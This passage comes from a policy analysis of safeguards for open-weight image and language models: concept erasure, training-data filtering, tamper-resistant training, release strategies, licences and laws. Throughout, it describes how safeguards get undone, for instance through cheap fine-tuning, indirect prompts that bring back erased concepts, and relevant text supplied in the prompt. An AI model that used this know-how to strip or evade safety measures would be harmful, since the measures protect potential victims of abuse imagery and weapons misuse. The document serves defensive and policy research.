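Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the erased concept, and γ is the upper limit on the average disturbance to the activations for other concepts. The overlap κ is the share of the erased concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. L measures how sharply a concept's chance of appearing can change when the activations change. If κ is zero, the formula requires no disturbance. Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. If ε and L are the same for both, erasing dogs requires at least 3.3 times as much disturbance as erasing castles.

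Their experiments on thirteen methods fit the theory. STEREO removed the target concepts almost completely, but it preserved only 32% of pictures of related concepts when it erased castles and 2% when it erased dogs. SEOT, a milder method, preserved 85% on average, but the erased concept returned for about a quarter of prompts that hinted at it without naming it. ESD had the same weakness. After it erased horses, the model still drew them when a prompt mentioned a jockey.

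The theorem is about activations, so it doesn't directly give the number of spoiled pictures, and the experiments covered objects, not sexual content. But nudity probably overlaps with swimwear, medical illustration and classical painting, so a developer who erases it thoroughly should expect to lose some of those too.

Ziv and Sharif found existing erasure methods much less effective on faster, distilled models that need only four steps. These models react more strongly to small changes, and distillation distorts the direction that erasure relies on. Their own method, designed for such models, reduced the share of unsafe pictures from FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for earlier methods. Distillation weakens erasure, which adds no delay, and makes a filter's fixed delay more noticeable.

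Some newer erasure research makes a more limited claim than the 2023 abstract. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker can write any prompt but will not train the model further, because further training can in principle restore an erased concept.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns material it would otherwise have to withhold. They search the data for unwanted documents or pictures, remove them, and then train as usual.

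On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data was filtered, still produced 417 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4, which had no such filtering, produced 796. The filtering probably accounts for much of the reduction, though version 2.0 also had a different text encoder.

The most detailed test on language models comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their full filter has two stages:

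1. A program searches every document for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to be about the dangerous subject.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. That share should fall for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends only on the amount of text, while training computation also grows with the number of parameters.

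The amount of computation may understate the cost of filtering, however. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6,900 at the rental price in the BELLS-O test. By a common rule of thumb, training on 550 billion tokens takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion operations, or roughly 16,000 GPU-hours at a realistic speed. Filtering may have taken nearly a fifth as many GPU-hours as training, perhaps because the GPUs sat idle while ordinary processors searched for keywords.

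O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. In the last phase of training, where they compared both versions of the filter, the classifier would have kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Even the keyword-only filter did not measurably reduce performance on subjects outside biology.

The filtered models did no better than chance on test questions about the dangerous subject when they had to answer without a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and they still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. The other safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much further training. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles had no effect on the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking,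 an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.

Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs and would have cost around $100. A well-funded group could continue for much longer. Casper and colleagues question whether thousands of steps are a meaningful barrier when they can cost only tens of dollars, and note that nobody knows how hard it is for an attacker to obtain suitable text.

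Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is reassuring only if the model adds little to the search, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge searches less well than one that has it.

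### Why filtering worked less well for gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues cite a contrary result from OpenAI, whose filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their keyword search flagged in the main training data. OpenAI instead reused filters from GPT-4o and reduced several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The remaining half may still repeat a fact often enough for a model to learn it.

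Size could matter too, as gpt-oss-120b has 17 times as many parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that larger models need less further training, relative to their original training, to recover what a filter removed. In its largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 13 times as much text after filtering out individual tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering out whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies compared it with different unlearning methods.

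No one can say how much of the gpt-oss result comes from the filter and how much from the model's size, partly because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does little to prevent simpler behaviour, such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests, or to remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics.

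### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a difficult subject to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from whose training it had removed material on cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

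| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

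The filtering may have had a small effect partly because it started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company removed security material from the later training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning. The model probably also learned much of what an attacker needs from general coding practice, which Moonshot kept.

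AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had the modest aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it at hacking. Its general coding ability remained strong, with a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Calculating how much coding ability Moonshot gave up would require a score for the version without the cuts.

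### The three methods compared

| Method | Who pays | When | Loss of quality | Effort to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | After the main training | Some harmless requests refused | Dozens of training steps; under $200 for one 70-billion-parameter model |
| Concept erasure | Developer | After the main training; perhaps half an hour per concept | Related pictures get worse, especially with thorough methods | Sometimes only the right input; further training can restore the concept |
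| Data filtering | Developer | Before and during the main training | Small outside the filtered subject; harmless documents on the subject may go too | Over 10,000 steps in the best test, much less for a weak filter; none if the user supplies the information |

A developer can add refusal training or erasure to a finished model and correct a mistake within days. A mistake in the filter on the training data may not show until the end of a long training run, and the developer may have to start again. But filtering has lasted longest when models are trained further, because the model has to learn the subject rather than recover it.

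All three methods lower quality for all users. Someone can disable a runtime filter for one task and keep it for others, but a virologist with a legitimate question cannot turn off a filter that ran before training.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to make the other safeguards harder to undo. A common version has two loops. The inner loop copies the model and simulates an attacker who trains the copy for K steps to restore the unwanted ability. The outer loop then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its performance on harmless tasks. In simplified form, training reduces

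L_harmless(θ) − λ × L_attack(θ_K)

Here θ is the model's weights and θ_K is the weights after K simulated attack steps. L_harmless is the error on ordinary tasks and L_attack is the attacker's remaining error, which the developer wants to be high. λ sets how much quality on ordinary tasks the developer will give up for resistance to attack.

Simulating attacks makes training slower. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), training a safeguard into an image model took 35 hours on one high-end consumer GPU, and making it tamper-resistant took another 36. Each pass through the data took about four times as long in the second stage, and simulating five attack steps instead of three added another third to that time. The second stage roughly doubled the developer's total training time but did not change the compute needed to run the model.

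The protection tends to be weaker than its developers report. According to Casper and colleagues, papers often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers have usually broken the best methods within several hundred training steps. A model trained against one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

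*DETER* (2026) works against the unwanted subject throughout the main training instead of after it, and achieved the best balance of resistance and general ability when it also filtered the data. Its tests used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted subject. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) rearranges a model's weights so that special software can run it at almost normal speed, but training it is much slower. That would also slow down a hospital or university with a good reason to adapt the model.

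Showing that dangerous information is gone from a model does not prove that the safeguard will last. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) built a model that contained none of the removed information by two mathematical measures, yet the model regained the ability in a single training step. Two models can behave identically but learn at different speeds because their weights are arranged differently. The example is deliberately extreme and does not contradict the durability that O'Brien and colleagues measured, but it does mean that such measurements apply only to the attacks people have tried.

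The realistic aim is therefore to make removal expensive. If altering a model cost $20,000 instead of $200, each user's share in the earlier example of 10,000 users would rise from two cents to $2, which would deter almost nobody. The higher cost could stop a hobbyist who alters models for fun, but a criminal group or a company that sells uncensored models could easily afford it.

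## What this means for release policy

A runtime filter published with a model's weights mainly protects people who are willing to keep it, so the developer should ignore the filter when estimating how much harm determined users could do with the model.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports results with and without a moderation filter. The company, which makes the FLUX image generators, hired the firm Cinder to attack its five open FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder used written prompts and uploaded pictures to try to produce sexual images of real people and of children. It found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as in other popular open-weight image models. Further tests suggested that standard moderation during use would remove nearly all of the rest. That last result applies only where someone chooses to run the moderation, so the evidence about the weights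 people download is the comparison with other models.

### What a default filter prevents

Many people keep default settings, as most owners of diesel pickups kept their emissions controls, so a filter that is on by default can still prevent accidents and impulsive misuse. Its value depends on who causes the harm:

remaining harm = H_c × (1 − k_c × e) + H_d × (1 − k_d × e)

Without a filter, accidental and casual users would cause harm H_c, and determined users would cause harm H_d. The shares of these two groups that keep the filter on are k_c and k_d, and e is the share of harmful outputs that the filter catches. The table is based on the illustrative assumptions that the filter catches 90% of harmful outputs, that 80% of casual users keep it on and that no determined user does. The division of harm between the two groups is also illustrative.

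| Hazard | Harm from determined users | Harm the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected nudity in a classroom | 5% | 68% |
| Fake sexual images of acquaintances | 50% | 36% |
| Help with biological weapons | 99% | 0.7% |

A developer that tested this filter on its own servers would measure 90% protection against all three hazards. After releasing the weights, it could still rely on the filter to make classrooms safer, but not to prevent biological attacks. Fake sexual images are the hardest case to judge because a filter might stop some people who would make one on impulse, but nobody has measured how many.

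Full release with an optional filter places little burden on the developer. Users who keep the filter give up time and memory, which can be scarce. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an open-weight generator that runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 5.6 gigabytes, leaving 2.4 for everything else. At half precision, a filter the size of the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4 would take up a quarter of the remaining memory.

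The main objection to this option is that the developer doesn't control the default. Most home users run the model in programs written by other developers, who can leave the filter out, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

### Hosted access first, weights later

A developer can offer a model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment and list it among the main technical approaches to managing open-weight models. This lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did something similar with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, though instead of hosting the model first, it published progressively larger versions, from the smallest in February to the full model in November.

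While the model is hosted and its weights are unreleased, the developer pays for the servers and monitoring, and researchers and businesses that need a copy on their own machines have to wait. Runtime safeguards apply to every user during this period, and the developer can learn from the requests they block what people try to do with the model. Those records probably understate the worst misuse, because offenders who avoid hosted models for fear of leaving records would wait for the weights.

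Once the weights are public, the developer loses the control it had while hosting the model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap still holds, a leading company that waits a year to release its weights may not keep the model's capabilities from the public, because a rival may publish a similar model first. The delay can still be useful if others use the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model is good at finding.

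### Release below a tested level of danger

Under a stricter rule, a developer publishes weights only if the model would be acceptably safe with every safeguard removed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas.

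Testing a model before release and withholding it if it fails can limit harm from determined users, because this does not depend on anyone leaving a safeguard in place. The developer pays for the test, and if the model fails, the developer gives up the release and the public goes without a useful model.

Cinder's test of FLUX.2 was less demanding. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it could not directly measure how well the safeguards would withstand further training or add-ons. The company expects altering its models to take more skill, data and computing power than altering others. That may be true, but people had already made hundreds of add-ons that reproduce real people's faces with the earlier Flux models, so users of this model family are known to carry out the attack that was not tested.

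A test with the safeguards removed can also understate the risk. It measures what one team could achieve in a few weeks, while attackers have as long as they like and can use techniques developed after the weights are released. The developer can allow for this by setting its limit well below the level it considers dangerous, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

The rule also suits some hazards better than others. A language model may lack the biological knowledge to help with a weapon, so a threshold makes sense. An image model that can draw realistic people is much closer to producing fake nudes, and a small add-on can supply the missing ability. A developer that demanded near-zero risk after alteration might never release a good open image model. In practice, developers compare their image models with those already available.

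### Licences that require filters

A developer can also require users to run a filter as a condition of the licence. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain a filter against unlawful or infringing content or to review outputs for such content before distributing or displaying them. A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model. Users also agree to cover the company's losses if someone sues over their outputs or their failure to use a required filter.

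The duty differs between models and customers:

| Model or customer | Licence | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Non-commercial | Filter or review |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Non-commercial | Filter or review |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| EU businesses hosting [dev] models themselves | Commercial | Filter or review; the company may require particular filters |

A home user can apparently meet the non-commercial duty by looking at each picture before sending it to anyone, without running a filter. But the licence also forbids removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model, so deleting the filter that came with the download might be a breach even if the user reviews every picture. The text does not make clear how the two clauses apply together.

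Users of the 4-billion-parameter model are not required to run a filter. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) describes the model as "fully open, no restrictions". It is also the smallest of the FLUX.2 models, and the company expects its [klein] models to be the most widely used on home computers. Cinder found the fewest vulnerabilities in the [klein] models, so safeguards in the weights may partly make up for the lack of a filter requirement. FLUX 3 Image Klein has a separate licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

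Enforcement is easiest against paying customers. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), a business must report usage data, such as how many images it generates, and must delete a model if Black Forest Labs tells it to. The business also pays for any work to make its filter compatible with the model. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. It cannot contact an anonymous person who downloaded a copy from someone else.

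The company has much firmer control over its own servers. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* reproduces the company's description of an earlier model, whose hosted version did not let developers adjust or remove the filters against child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images. For the downloadable version, the company relied on the licence.

A licence may achieve little. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A licence requirement to use a filter has the same weakness, since it mostly binds businesses that already want a filter for commercial reasons. It still gives the developer legal grounds to act against a public service that ignores it. Black Forest Labs sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models.

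### Model repositories and installers

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove altered models that the original developers cannot recall. Closing a few accounts might cut off much of the supply, since three accounts made 52% of the compressed uncensored language models that 10a Labs counted.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* notes that one of those accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the data were collected. The study does not report who removed them. The account had published 936 compressed copies, and their loss cut the total number of copies by 11%, leaving more than 7,200. If the other two accounts had also disappeared, nearly 4,000 copies would have remained, along with the 3,471 originals from which anyone could make new ones.

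Copies of a model survive in other formats and on other sites, especially Ollama, so 10a Labs concludes that the model remains available after one repository is removed. But programmers mostly build on models that are easy to install, such as Dolphin, so a takedown, like a default filter, can reduce casual use without stopping a determined user.

Closing whole accounts would also affect people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. Another of the three large accounts, RichardErkhov, compresses almost any model, so banning it would remove about 70 other models for every uncensored one. Many copies also come from a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers. Removing individual files would do less damage, though it would still affect novelists and security researchers who use uncensored models lawfully.

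The company hosting the models would pay for the review. Checking all 17,727 repositories that 10a Labs first collected would take about 2,950 hours at ten minutes each, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to handle appeals and new uploads. It could reduce the work and the harm to lawful users by focusing on models made to generate sexual images of real people or children. Civitai's experience suggests that such rules can keep some models off public pages, although thousands of the models it banned reappeared on Hugging Face.

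Installers, the programs that download and run models, could turn on a filter by default whenever a computer has enough memory, and offer a locked setting for schools and families. Their developers would pay to build and maintain this, and users would give up some memory. Many installers are open source, so anyone who objected could publish a version without the filter, which would make a legal duty to include it hard to enforce. A well-chosen default would still help users who never look at the settings.

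### Duties on hosts and app makers

A legal duty to use safeguards would work better on hosts than on home users, because a host controls the code around the model. It would cover hosted image editors, such as the Hugging Face Spaces that digitally undressed people on request, and it could cover apps built on someone else's server. It would also remove the temptation to undercut rivals by dropping safeguards, at least among companies subject to the same law.

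Such a duty is easier to justify now that classifiers cost less to run. For a host that spends $1 million a year on inference, a system with the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would add about $237,000 a year. A system with the roughly 1% overhead that Anthropic estimates for its newer classifiers would add about $10,000. But someone has to train and test a probe for each model, and a small host spreads the cost of that work over much less traffic. The table uses an illustrative figure of $20,000 a year for this preparation.

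| Yearly inference spending | Running cost at 1% | Preparation | Total as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | 21% |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | 3% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | 1.2% |

A duty could push small hosts out of the market even though classifiers are now cheap to run. Developers could prevent much of this by publishing a tested probe with the weights, so that hosts shared the cost of preparation. Hosts of image models can already buy checks from another company. WaveSpeedAI charges $0.001 per check, which would add 11% to the $0.009 starting price of an image from Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image Klein.

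Besides costing money, a compulsory filter blocks some lawful requests. A host that can be fined for missing illegal material but not for blocking lawful requests will probably set its filter too strictly. Limiting the duty to clearly illegal material and allowing appeals would reduce this problem. The law should also let hosts choose their own method, since a law that required the best classifier of 2025 would have locked in far higher computing costs than necessary.

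Some users would move to private machines or hosts abroad. That would require suitable hardware or a willing foreign company, so the duty could still prevent a good deal of casual misuse.

### Laws on intimate images and abuse material

The European Union now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, added the bans to the EU's AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They have applied since 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Violations carry the Act's highest category of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

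The EU ban covers more than apps advertised for undressing people. The provisional agreement from May also covered systems placed on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* likewise calls the final ban on intimate imagery conditional.

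Release policy for open-weight models will depend largely on what counts as a reasonable measure. A hosted service with no filter would be hard to defend now that filters take little compute. A developer that publishes weights could cite filtered training data, safety training and an optional filter. If regulators accepted the optional filter alone, they would be relying on a protection that anyone running the model can remove.

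The AI Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which usually has other components such as a user interface. The bans therefore apply to an app or website built around a model's weights, but may not apply to the weights alone. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so an app maker cannot avoid the bans by publishing the code. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model outside any business may not be placing it on the market in the legal sense. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

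Criminal law has to cover those private users. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, sharing sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive covers creating such an image only if the creator then makes it accessible to the public.

The law in England and Wales goes further for private users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making, or asking someone else to make, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the person never shares it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI tool optimised for child sexual abuse imagery. Such an offence can cover a file on a private computer, but the police can enforce it only if they find the file.

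American federal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers the images but not the models that can make them, so it does not require Hugging Face to remove an add-on trained on someone's face.

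Penalties for harmful outputs fall on the person who causes the harm and leave lawful users alone. But they usually come too late for the victim, and investigators may never identify an anonymous creator. Penalties for purpose-built tools can apply earlier, but they work only if a court can tell such a tool from a general one. An add-on labelled for undressing people is easy to classify, but a general image editor that can do the same thing is much harder. Toolmakers who know the law will also choose innocent labels.

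Transparency rules have a similar gap. Orrick notes that 2 December 2026 was also the deadline for generators already on the market to comply with the AI Act's requirement to mark their outputs as AI-generated. If the surrounding program adds the mark after the model finishes, a home user can remove that step, just as they can remove a filter.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts developers from some technical documentation requirements if they release an open-weight general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

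Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence restricted to non-commercial use does not count as free and open source. Oddly, this means that a model under the FLUX non-commercial licence, which requires filters or review, cannot qualify for the open-source exemption, while a model under Apache 2.0, which requires neither, can.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, whether or not they publish the weights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, calls for safeguards that withstand attacks, including attempts to train them away, and takes into account how the developer releases the model. That should make it hard to rely on a filter that users can remove. Özcan and colleagues read the code as encouraging developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings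 to the businesses that use their models, because monitoring after release is difficult.

### The case for openness and the test of marginal risk

Every restriction on open weights also harms people who would have used them well. Researchers can inspect a downloaded model's activations and repeat an experiment on the same version, which a hosted service may not allow. A hospital can process records without sending them to another company. Businesses can switch hosts or run the model themselves, which limits the power of a few large providers. Running a model locally also protects users from a provider that changes its rules or withdraws a model they rely on.

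The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98% more than the year before. They also cite a study's projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long run. They point out that there is little direct evidence of economic benefits from open-weight AI, so these figures are only indirect evidence that similar benefits are possible.

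In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the relevant danger is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Under their framework, analysts describe the threat, measure existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state what they are unsure about. They found much stronger evidence of added risk for fake intimate images than for cyberattacks.

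The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights now or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

Both judgements concerned the models of 2024. Open-weight models that are much better at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, need a new assessment. The framework remains useful because under it, critics cannot blame open models for harm that would have happened anyway, and a developer must explain why an extra release matters if similar weights are already public.

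Comparing each new model only with those already available can allow risk to grow in small steps. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous model available, and regulators accept each 5% increase, the danger doubles after 15 releases. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a chosen year, would show the total increase. Regulators would still need the comparison with current models to decide whether withholding one more release would achieve anything.

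### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on its risk and on evidence that safeguards work. Developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be effectively mitigated. Such a system would at least avoid treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

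The evidence on removal suggests that a model's release tier should depend on what it can do after a capable team has stripped its safeguards, rather than on how it behaves when released. If the stripped model adds little risk, the developer can publish the original with an optional filter. If the result is uncertain, hosted access and supervised copies for researchers would allow more testing. A model that would clearly help people cause mass casualties should stay on servers where runtime safeguards work.

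This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Supporters of openness have reason to resist that, because testing is expensive, so a strict system would favour large companies, and because officials could withhold useful models over speculative threats. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since waiting for clear proof could mean waiting until dangerous weights are already public. Their argument is strongest for harms that are severe and irreversible. If a model's worst likely output is an offensive story, the drawbacks of withholding it are easier to see than the benefits.

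A tiered system also needs more than one country or company to follow it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Black Forest Labs describes itself as the only European or American laboratory releasing leading open-weight image models, in competition with large Chinese companies. If it held its models back, some users would turn to rival models in which Cinder found over 10 times as many vulnerabilities, so the restriction could make things worse.

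That is a good argument for releasing FLUX.2 if the difference remains after users alter the models. Cinder could check by giving a team the same budget to remove the safeguards from each model and then repeating the test. If the altered FLUX models still had far fewer vulnerabilities, the safer release would have an advantage even among users determined to remove its safeguards. If the gap disappeared, the advantage would apply only to people who use the models as published.
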